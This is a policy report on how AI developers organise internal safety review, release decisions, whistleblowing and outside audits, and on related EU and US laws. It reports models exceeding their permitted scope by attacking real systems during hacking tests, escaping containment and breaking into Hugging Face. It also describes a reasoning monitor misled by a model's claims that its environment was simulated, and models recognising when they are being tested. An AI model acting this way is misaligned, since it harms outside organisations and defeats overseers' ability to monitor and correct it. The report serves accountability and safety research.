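The longer investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure to align the models, mainly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task.

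The researchers reached this view by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that it was less certain than its written reasoning implied. OpenAI had locked away the research model behind most of its own incident, so its staff could not run similar experiments on it.

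None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had revealed misbehaviour this serious. The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no legitimate solution, but it has since added one. Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions in about 80% of these simulated tests, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The lower rate is still troubling, even though a simulation may not predict what the models would do on the real internet.

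Anthropic now has a monitor that blocks suspicious actions during tests, ends the task and alerts a person. In trials, it reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another new monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated. A model could therefore mislead safety staff who rely on that monitor.

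Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on them for several weeks. Some of that training was still on hold at the end of August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune reports that the popular AI commentator Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed both companies' pauses but wrote that the next ones should come before an incident. The pauses show that somebody at Anthropic has the power to stop tests and training, but as at OpenAI, the public doesn't know who used it.

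### Reporting a breach of the policy

Employees can report suspected breaches of Anthropic's policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose between at least two recipients, including the officer and an executive who does not report to him. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, one possible recipient must be a director. The company must investigate, give the board a summary every quarter and tell it promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk.

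In early 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. It also promises to protect people who report problems and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. This is better than what the expert panel found at Boeing, where some managers who set an employee's pay could also investigate that employee's safety reports. However, apart from whatever whistleblower law adds, employees have only the company's promise to protect them. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the number of reports, so outsiders can't tell whether employees trust the system.

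Anthropic discloses some breaches and lapses. In 2024 it reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that others had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The August 2026 Risk Report described more serious problems, including, according to thezvi, AI agents with access to sensitive resources that ran without monitoring or restrictions. The Next Web's headline refers to another problem, 133 million chats with contractors held while the company's bioweapon filters were off. thezvi found some of the disclosures alarming but gave the company credit for volunteering them.

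### Outside reviewers

About once a year, an outside firm must check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This review doesn't cover whether the company's judgements were right.

The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if a model has passed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, but the policy lets the two executives approve a report before the reviewers have seen it.

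Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review even when none is required. It did not demand one for the August report, and thezvi would like it to do so next time at the latest. METR still reviewed two sections. METR's *Updates* lists the reviews as published on 20 October and 5 November, at least two months after the report came out. A review that the company arranges can be as thorough as one that the trust demands, but the company can decide not to arrange the next one.

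METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the test incidents allows more time and access than its arrangement with OpenAI. It initially runs for eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI's offices. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators. METR's list of publications, which runs to 5 November, does not include the results.

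The longer period should give investigators time to check more of what the company tells them. In the 2025 trial, the reviewers had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and they acknowledged that a developer could have exploited that assumption.

### The trust after the stock-market filing

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep investors from pushing the company away from its mission. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh that mission and the interests of affected people alongside profit. The trust adds a special class of shares that lets outsiders help choose those directors, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. Anthropic describes the trust as five people with no financial interest in the company, whose power to choose directors would grow until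 they chose a majority.

The trust has not always had five members. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) reports two empty seats in March 2026 and says that experts in national security and global governance had replaced trustees with backgrounds in AI safety. The wiki's own check only partly confirmed this entry. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, has also been appointed. His experience of bank supervision is relevant, but trustees without technical training may rely more on the company's explanation of its test results.

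On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Fortune* reported that the trust will elect a majority of the board, while a company owned by the seven founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Amodei and Kaplan, the two executives who approve Anthropic's risk decisions, are both founders, so they will also share control of most shareholder votes.

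Founder control could help the safety function. If Anthropic withheld another model like Mythos Preview, outside shareholders could not outvote the founders to change the strategy. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces their financial interest in a risky launch, and they can do so without losing voting control. Even before the details were public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duty to balance profit with its mission could lead some investors to value its shares less.

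But founder control doesn't help when the founders want a launch that safety staff oppose. Only the trust can then overrule them. If Amodei and Kaplan approve a model that the trustees consider dangerous, the trustees have no vote unless the approval relies heavily on marginal risk. They could demand an outside review, but the policy doesn't delay the launch until that review is finished. They could also replace directors, and a new board could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That threat is powerful, but acting on it would be slow and would probably cause a crisis, so trustees may hesitate to do so over a single model. OpenAI's board committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

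The trust's power over the board has no end date, but the company can amend it. If an amendment depends on a shareholder vote, the founders' 50.1% could decide it. Their control of that vote ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. In a dispute over a release, the right to delay it until outside reviewers finish their work would be more useful to the trustees than the right to replace the board, and much less disruptive.

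## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: safety review inside larger companies

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI each belong to a company that also runs other large businesses. Safety staff who want to delay a model may therefore have to persuade executives at the parent company as well as at the laboratory. None of the three seems to have announced an equivalent of OpenAI's board committee, which can halt a release.

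### Google DeepMind's launch forum and councils

Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models for Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. The Launch Review forum approves its model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Formally, this gives the forum more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. But the report doesn't list the forum's members or say whom they answer to. If the executives responsible for Gemini sit on it, they may be approving their own launches.

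Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the company's rules for dangerous models. Version 3.1, from 17 April, was still the latest version the company listed in July. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, and adds lower "tracked" levels for some risks. Staff test a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company. If the model has reached a critical level, they also write a safety case.

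Google DeepMind can then release the model to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. High-risk internal uses need the same approval if the danger is that the model pursues its own goals or speeds up AI research. Further training does not need this approval, although the company must protect the weights adequately. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind would treat a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach as a high-risk internal use.

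The framework's one-paragraph governance section doesn't identify the governance function, though for releases it is presumably the Launch Review forum. The February 2025 version was more specific, giving three councils as examples of bodies that would review and approve the company's response when a model approached a critical level: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but the governance section thin.

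In April 2025 Google DeepMind said that co-founder Shane Legg led its AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Helen King, who was in charge of responsibility work. People this senior are hard to ignore, but under the Basel guidelines, a bank's chief operating officer could not also serve as its chief risk officer. It is unclear what part the two councils now play in releases.

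Alphabet's directors are involved mainly through the AGI Futures Council, which includes some of them and Google's senior managers. It makes recommendations to the board and management on the long-term risks and opportunities of AGI, including safety, security and ambitious scientific projects. The council gives directors a regular chance to hear about safety, but it doesn't approve launches.

Google has also kept firm control of DeepMind. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks in which DeepMind sought more legal independence. Google's executives can therefore presumably overrule both approvals and objections from DeepMind's reviewers.

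Reviewers at Google DeepMind may also accept more risk from a model if another company already offers one with similar abilities and weaker safeguards. Anthropic's board and trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on this argument. Google DeepMind's framework requires no such additional approval, so the same unnamed body decides how much a rival's weaker safeguards should count.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

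Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Within days, anyone could use the model for free. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that this was an "experimental" release to collect feedback. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

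The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long, and outside experts complained to TechCrunch that it left out important results. Google published more detail later that month.

If Doshi was right, Google's reviewers had their results in time to object, and only the public got them late. But outsiders couldn't check this while the model was spreading, and a card published after launch can't show whether reviewers finished their work before it. Labeling the model "experimental" also gave little protection when it was open to everyone. The current framework makes a much narrower exception, letting the company skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

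The timing of outside tests is more troubling. In August 2025, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking a safety-testing pledge it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google told *Time* that it was keeping its commitments, but that it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after the release. The institute's findings therefore could not have affected the decision to launch.

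Google handled Gemini 3 better later that year. It gave the institute early access, obtained assessments from outside firms including Apollo Research, and published a report at launch explaining why it considered the model safe to release.

### Meta's two decision-makers

Meta is clearer than Google about who decides whether to release a model. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. They also decide whether to release it, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards.

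Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, supervises the director. He also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the models, according to *Alexandr Wang*, a profile on the company's website. The director therefore depends on the head of the developing department for management, resources and release authority, which the strictest car safety reviews would not allow.

The framework is also inconsistent about who can approve a release. One passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the director do so, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director could release a model that Wang had doubts about only under the first passage. Neither passage covers the more important case, in which the director wants to stop a launch and Wang wants to go ahead. Wang would probably get his way, since he is the director's boss.

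Meta first used this process in public for Muse Spark, which it unveiled on 8 April 2026, as Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reports. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the steps:

1. Staff tested training checkpoints at regular intervals, along with a helpful-only version.
2. They could not rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so Meta rated it "high risk" without safeguards.
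3. Meta trained the model to refuse such requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse.
4. It lowered the rating to "moderate or lower", which allows release.

Wang and the director were the key decision-makers on the ratings. Legal, policy, risk and compliance teams also took part in the review, which is useful, but a lawyer can't easily tell whether a biology test was hard enough.

Meta's safety staff had to start work before the launch because the company gave early checkpoints to a small percentage of its users. Before doing so, Meta made a preliminary assessment and switched on the chemical and biological safeguards. This is a sensible rule, since even a small percentage of Meta's users could be a very large number of people.

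The tests also show one advantage of working inside the company. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. In Meta's own study, the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% of samples from internal ones. The model may have seen the public tests, or discussions of them, during training. A safety team that can write private tests is therefore likely to get results that better reflect the model's normal behaviour, though a model can also suspect a test without saying so.

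Meta's full report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the company unveiled the model. That is nearly as long as the wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's first model card. Under the framework, Meta promises only to publish such reports "in a timely manner".

### What Meta's director can count on

Wang must ensure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art safety work. This promise is broader than OpenAI's offer of 20% of computing power to its Superalignment team, but it specifies no amounts. A director who needs more has to ask Wang, who needs the same chips to train models.

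Meta plans to let employees report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously, with protection from retaliation. All reports will go to an internal governance team, the director and Wang, so Wang would receive any complaint about himself. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, lets employees take complaints about its responsible officer to a director of the company.

The governance team checks Meta's risk management from time to time, and the company's board oversees compliance. Neither has a stated role in approving individual models. The board could intervene, but the framework doesn't require anyone to tell it if Wang overrules the director.

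Meta has also loosened its promise to stop development. Its earlier *Frontier AI Framework* described a similar staged review process, and METR quotes its pledge to "stop development" of a model at the critical level if the risk could not be mitigated. The new version allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". This is still a condition, but it gives the people who want to continue more room to decide what it means.

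### Meta's automated product reviews

Meta has a separate risk review for new products and features across the company, including Facebook and Instagram. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Previously, a feature generally needed approval from reviewers outside the team that built it. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire, usually receives an immediate decision with a list of risks and requirements, and then confirms that it has met the requirements.

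Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complex problems. However, the documents NPR saw suggested that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Business Insider reported that in October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the organisation that carried out the reviews.

There are good arguments for some automation. Human reviewers get tired and may approve minor changes without reading them, and software has no financial stake in the launch. But the automated decision relies on answers from the team that wants to launch, so it may miss a risk that the team has overlooked or played down, whereas a human reviewer might ask to try the product.

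NPR's report concerned product reviews, so it is weak evidence about how Meta tests whether a model can help with biological weapons. It is more relevant to how Meta reviews the products it later builds with an approved model, such as a feature for teenagers or a tool that can act on someone's behalf.

### Muse Spark 1.1 and the outside break-in

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems during a hacking test. A Meta spokesperson quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) blamed Irregular, which had also built Anthropic's tests, for a misconfiguration that left the model with internet access. Meta was the third major developer to report such an incident, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), and did so right after launching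 its first coding agent.

A month earlier, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) had reported that the model solved 92.9% of the tasks in a standard set of hacking exercises but only 0.8% of those in ExploitGym, the much harder test that OpenAI was running when its agents escaped. GPT-5.5 solved 14.8% of the ExploitGym tasks. So even a model that did very badly on the harder test could break into a real organisation. Reviewers could make a serious mistake if they loosen the restrictions on the test environment because of a low score.

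Meta concluded that without safeguards the model might reach "high risk" for cyberattacks, and it added protections for customers. Those protections apply to the released product, but not to tests that developers run without safeguards.

Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta two days after the disclosure to ask about its containment, its monitoring and who authorises weaker safeguards during tests. The last question is hard to answer from Meta's published documents. Wang oversees the whole evaluation process under the framework, so he is ultimately responsible. But the framework doesn't name anyone below him who must approve a test's network connections or who can end a test that goes wrong. The governance section of the Muse Spark 1.1 report is one short paragraph and, unlike the first Muse Spark report, doesn't identify the decision-makers.

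### xAI's unnamed risk owners

xAI develops the Grok models and became part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. It was slow to settle its safety rules. In its first draft, in February 2025, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) came out on 20 August, about three months late. The company replaced it at the end of the year with xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with California's law on frontier AI.

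xAI's current *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) has been in force since 30 June. The company may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for safety. It must fully assess a frontier model at least once a year and may run smaller tests after an update or a serious incident.

The condition on development is broader than anything METR found at xAI six months earlier. In its December 2025 comparison, METR listed xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among those with conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind and Meta were on both lists.

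The framework is vague about who makes this judgement. xAI assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, but doesn't give their names or job titles. Owning a risk is a first-line job in the three lines model, so a company could have an owner for every listed risk and still have nobody independent to check their work. An owner who also has to ship the next version of Grok would have much the same conflict of interest as the Boeing engineers who approved systems they had designed.

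xAI also says it may temporarily shut down a system if leaving it on would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk. This is a form of stop authority, but an engineer who sees a problem at night needs to know whether they can use it themselves or have to wake someone. The framework lists "employee escalation" among the ways in which the company learns of incidents, without giving the employee a right to halt anything.

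### How many people work on safety at xAI?

*The Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that, according to former employees, xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A former employee told *The Verge* the same month that safety was "a dead org" at xAI and that Musk was trying to make Grok less restrained.

Musk answered the criticism on X, his social network. He argued that safety was everyone's job, and that Tesla and SpaceX made safe cars and rockets without a separate safety team.

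In his reply, Musk defends the lack of a separate team but gives no staff numbers, so he does not rebut the former employees' main claim. They spoke anonymously and may have had grievances, but their accounts are consistent with each other. Musk has a point that engineers should not leave safety to another department. But ISO 26262, the automotive safety standard, makes safety part of every engineer's work and still calls for an independent assessor of the most dangerous systems.

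Former staff of a competitor also criticized xAI. WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI’s Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX’s* describes a letter that several nonprofits signed before SpaceX's public share offering. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who co-founded one of the nonprofits, said xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among leading developers. He knows the field well but did not work at xAI and is judging it mainly from outside.

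The change of owner makes the reporting line harder to trace. SpaceX's directors could in principle let xAI's safety staff report without going through xAI's managers, though Musk leads both businesses. It is not publicly known whether they have done so.

### Access to weights and training data

None of the three companies' frameworks gives safety staff a standing right to use model weights or training data. The published rules mostly restrict access. For some advanced models, Google DeepMind recommends controls that would prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone. Meta limits who can read or change weights and gives each checkpoint a sensitivity score that determines how tightly it is protected. xAI grants access according to a person's role.

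These controls are sensible defences against theft. Their effect on safety work depends on how the company defines an assessor's role. If the role includes fine-tuning and reading activations, the controls may add only a few hours of paperwork. If the role is limited to running tests on a finished model, the assessor has little more than black-box access, despite being an employee.

The documents contain a few clues about access to model weights and training data. Meta's testers could use checkpoints and a helpful-only version of the model, but they may have done so through an interface, without direct access to the weights. xAI lists reviews of training data among the methods it may use to analyse a risk, which is the closest any of the three companies comes to promising that assessors will examine the data. Google DeepMind's suggested security measures include checking training data for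 tampering, which a security engineer could do without considering whether the model could learn something dangerous from the data.

The frameworks also set no minimum testing time and give assessors no special protection from dismissal. None of the three companies seems to have published a case in which its reviewers stopped a release against the wishes of the people who built the model.

### How outsiders grade them

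The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, and the institute averaged their marks. These are the grades of the five American companies:

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Governance and accountability, July 2026 |
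|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |

Three of the governance grade's four measures cover whistleblowing and the fourth covers the company's legal structure and mandate, so the grade has less to do with launch decisions than its name suggests. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

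The institute covers decision-making mostly in its grade for safety frameworks. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of executives, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits. At xAI, it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. The criticism about procedure may be partly out of date, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and xAI's new framework took effect on 30 June.

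The institute relied mainly on public information and companies' answers to a survey, and acknowledges that it often can't tell bad practice from poor disclosure. This matters most for xAI, which did not return the survey, and for Google, whose councils might work better than its one paragraph on governance suggests. METR's comparison recorded whether a framework contained accountability provisions but did not grade how well they worked.

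Google could resolve much of the doubt about its safety review by publishing who sits on the Launch Review forum and whether a member from outside the Gemini business can block a release.

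## Laws and pledges on internal safety roles

AI developers have mostly designed their own safety roles, but outsiders now have some say in them. In 2025 the EU published a code of practice that describes who should hold each responsibility and what resources they should have. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, and six companies signed a pledge at the White House in September 2026. The EU's code is by far the most specific of these, but signing it is voluntary.

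### Four responsibilities in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives them one way to show that they have met those duties. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. The drafters assumed that the chapter would cover between five and 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

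Companies that sign the chapter commit to assigning four responsibilities for "systemic risks", such as attacks with biological weapons or people losing control of a model.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
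| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking this work, including by assessing risks | An executive who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the work is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

The last three responsibilities match the three lines of defense that many large companies use. The executive in charge of support and monitoring "must not also be responsible for" the business activities that may create the risk. The Basel guidelines have a similar rule for a bank's chief risk officer, but no other AI law or pledge discussed here seems to have one.

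Several developers would struggle to meet this condition. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also its chief science officer, and OpenAI's safety teams report to a vice president of research and safety. Either company could name a different executive for the monitoring role, so these job titles alone don't prove that either one falls short.

The condition also has a loophole. Following all four arrangements in the table counts as fulfilling the commitment, but a company that divides the work differently can still argue that its own arrangement suits its structure. The code also doesn't protect the monitoring executive's job or pay, whereas the Basel guidelines would require the board to approve decisions about either.

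Signatories also commit to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The board and executives must oversee how the company allocates these resources, but the code doesn't set a specific share of computing power. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a specific share, but the team had nobody outside management to appeal to when the computing power didn't arrive.

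The code also lists signs of a "healthy risk culture", including incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, "sufficient independence" for the staff who assess risks, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. Boeing's 2016 survey of its certification unit is a good example of what such a survey can reveal. The code offers these signs only as examples, and signatories don't have to run a survey or publish its results.

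### What evaluators should be able to see

Under an appendix to the chapter, a company's own model evaluators and outside evaluators should get adequate access, information and time on the same terms.

| Subject | What evaluation teams should have | How the wording limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside of the model | Activations, gradients, logits, written reasoning "and/or other technical details" | "As appropriate"; the company must consider security risks |
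| Less restricted versions | The version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model | "As appropriate"; a helpful-only model only "if it exists" |
| Information | Model specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past results | "As appropriate" for the risk and the test method |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests | At least 20 business days is an example, not a fixed minimum |
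| Resources | Computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs; staff; engineering help | "Adequate" |

Logits are the raw scores from which a model picks its next word, and gradients show how small changes to the weights or the input would change the result. An evaluator with access to logits could use the method of Jones and colleagues to forecast rare failures. Access to gradients is close to white-box access. The appendix doesn't mention direct access to weights or earlier checkpoints, but it lists fine-tuning as a technique for drawing out a model's full abilities. To fine-tune a model, evaluators need either the weights or an interface that lets them train a copy.

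The qualifiers do constrain companies somewhat. The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, using best practice or something better, so a company can't fairly refuse access to activations just because it is inconvenient. But the company is the first to judge what is appropriate. For example, it might give its evaluators five days before a launch and argue that this is enough because their tests are automated and familiar. The argument might succeed, because the code lets the time depend on the test method and how new it is, even if five days are too few to catch rare behaviour.

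The appendix leaves a larger gap during development, because it applies only to the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before placing a model on the EU market and repeat after certain major changes. Earlier tests can be "lighter-touch" and don't have to follow the appendix. An evaluator with a good claim to twenty days with the finished model may therefore have no claim to time with a checkpoint from the middle of training.

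The code is stronger on reporting. For each model, a signatory must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, what access and resources its internal evaluators received and how it decided to go ahead with the model. The AI Office can compare these answers across companies, which nobody outside them could do before. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed.

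### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can show its compliance in other ways.

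Even for developers that sign the code, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, according to the introduction reproduced in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition (Zacherl, 2025).

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

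These powers apply to internal safety roles only indirectly, because the Commission enforces the Act and not the code. Article 55 of the Act requires companies to test their most advanced models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It doesn't cover who reports to whom. If a signatory put its head of research in charge of monitoring risks, the Commission would probably have to show that the company had assessed or reduced those risks badly as a result. It could at least demand the records of the decision and ask which of the evaluators' requests had been refused.

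The Commission also needs people who can understand the answers. In their statement, the drafters asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that the AI Office's staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. The FAA had similar legal powers over Boeing but too few engineers to use them well.

### Does a research exemption cover internal testing?

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by models during testing. But The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought a research exemption put such testing outside the Act.

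Article 2 of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. On a plain reading, this covers the unreleased research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since researchers could hardly work if every experiment needed the paperwork of a product launch.

The text also offers good arguments that the Act applies. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents broke into real servers. OpenAI could answer that the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory, whereas it thought it was running a closed test. Article 55 is harder for OpenAI to answer. It requires companies to deal with risks from the "development" of their most advanced models as well as from their sale and use, and "development" would mean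 little if it excluded everything before launch. Some of the agents that broke in were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

The exemption therefore looks weak for tests of released models and much stronger for a model that a company keeps to itself. That would be awkward, because the most capable models are often unreleased. Signatories to the code take a broader view. They accept that risk management includes development before a model reaches the market, and they commit to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so a court may have to decide how far the exemption goes.

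### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and then follow it. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Its framework must describe, among other things:

- the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry out the framework;
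- how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The company decides what to write under each heading. If its framework puts the head of research in charge of approving safety tests, the company can comply with SB 53 by describing that arrangement honestly and following it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risks.

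Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, though they can set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are useful because outsiders know least about internal deployment, but the state doesn't have to publish them. They may also arrive late. Early versions of Mythos Preview caused a few dozen significant incidents within weeks, and a quarterly summary could have reached the state after Anthropic had replaced those versions.

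New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold as California's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

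A 72-hour reporting deadline could improve communication inside a company, because a developer can't report what its on-call staff haven't passed on. In July, OpenAI's incident leaders didn't know about the agents' message board, which other responders had found eight days earlier. However, the definition of a critical incident is narrow. In California, most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify.

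Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

An auditor could discover that a company had promised its evaluators a helpful-only model and never provided one. But an auditor who checks a company only against its own framework would find no such breach if the framework promised the evaluators nothing. None of the three laws seems to require a company to keep its head of safety out of research, protect that person from dismissal or give them a route to the board. Nor do they seem to set a minimum testing time or give safety staff a right to see weights and training data.

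The limited evidence is a reason to be careful about which protections for internal safety roles the law requires, but a weak reason to require none. Nobody has shown which structure works best at an AI developer, and forcing American banks to appoint a chief risk officer had no detectable effect on risk. A duty to tell the board when the chief executive overrules the head of safety would add very little burden, and the OCC already imposes a similar duty on large banks.

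### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 does more to protect safety staff who report dangers than to support their work inside the company. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not use contracts to stop these employees from reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with authority to investigate.

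California also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the employee who reports a concern monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but withhold each report from any officer or director accused in it. Under Meta's framework, every report goes to Alexandr Wang. If Meta used the same channel to meet California's requirement and Wang counted as an officer, it would need to make an exception for reports that accuse him.

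If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This matters because a company can nearly always find some fault in an employee's work.

The protection covers employees but not contractors, and it may not cover a product engineer who happens to discover a danger. Such an engineer can still use California's general whistleblower law, but that law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous test may be legal. New York's RAISE Act seems to have no whistleblower rules of its own, but the state's general labour law partly makes up for this by protecting workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

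Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. SB 53 would protect their emails to managers above them if assessing catastrophic risk was part of their job and they reasonably believed the danger was serious enough. It would not protect a later conversation with *The New York Times*, because it does not list journalists as recipients.

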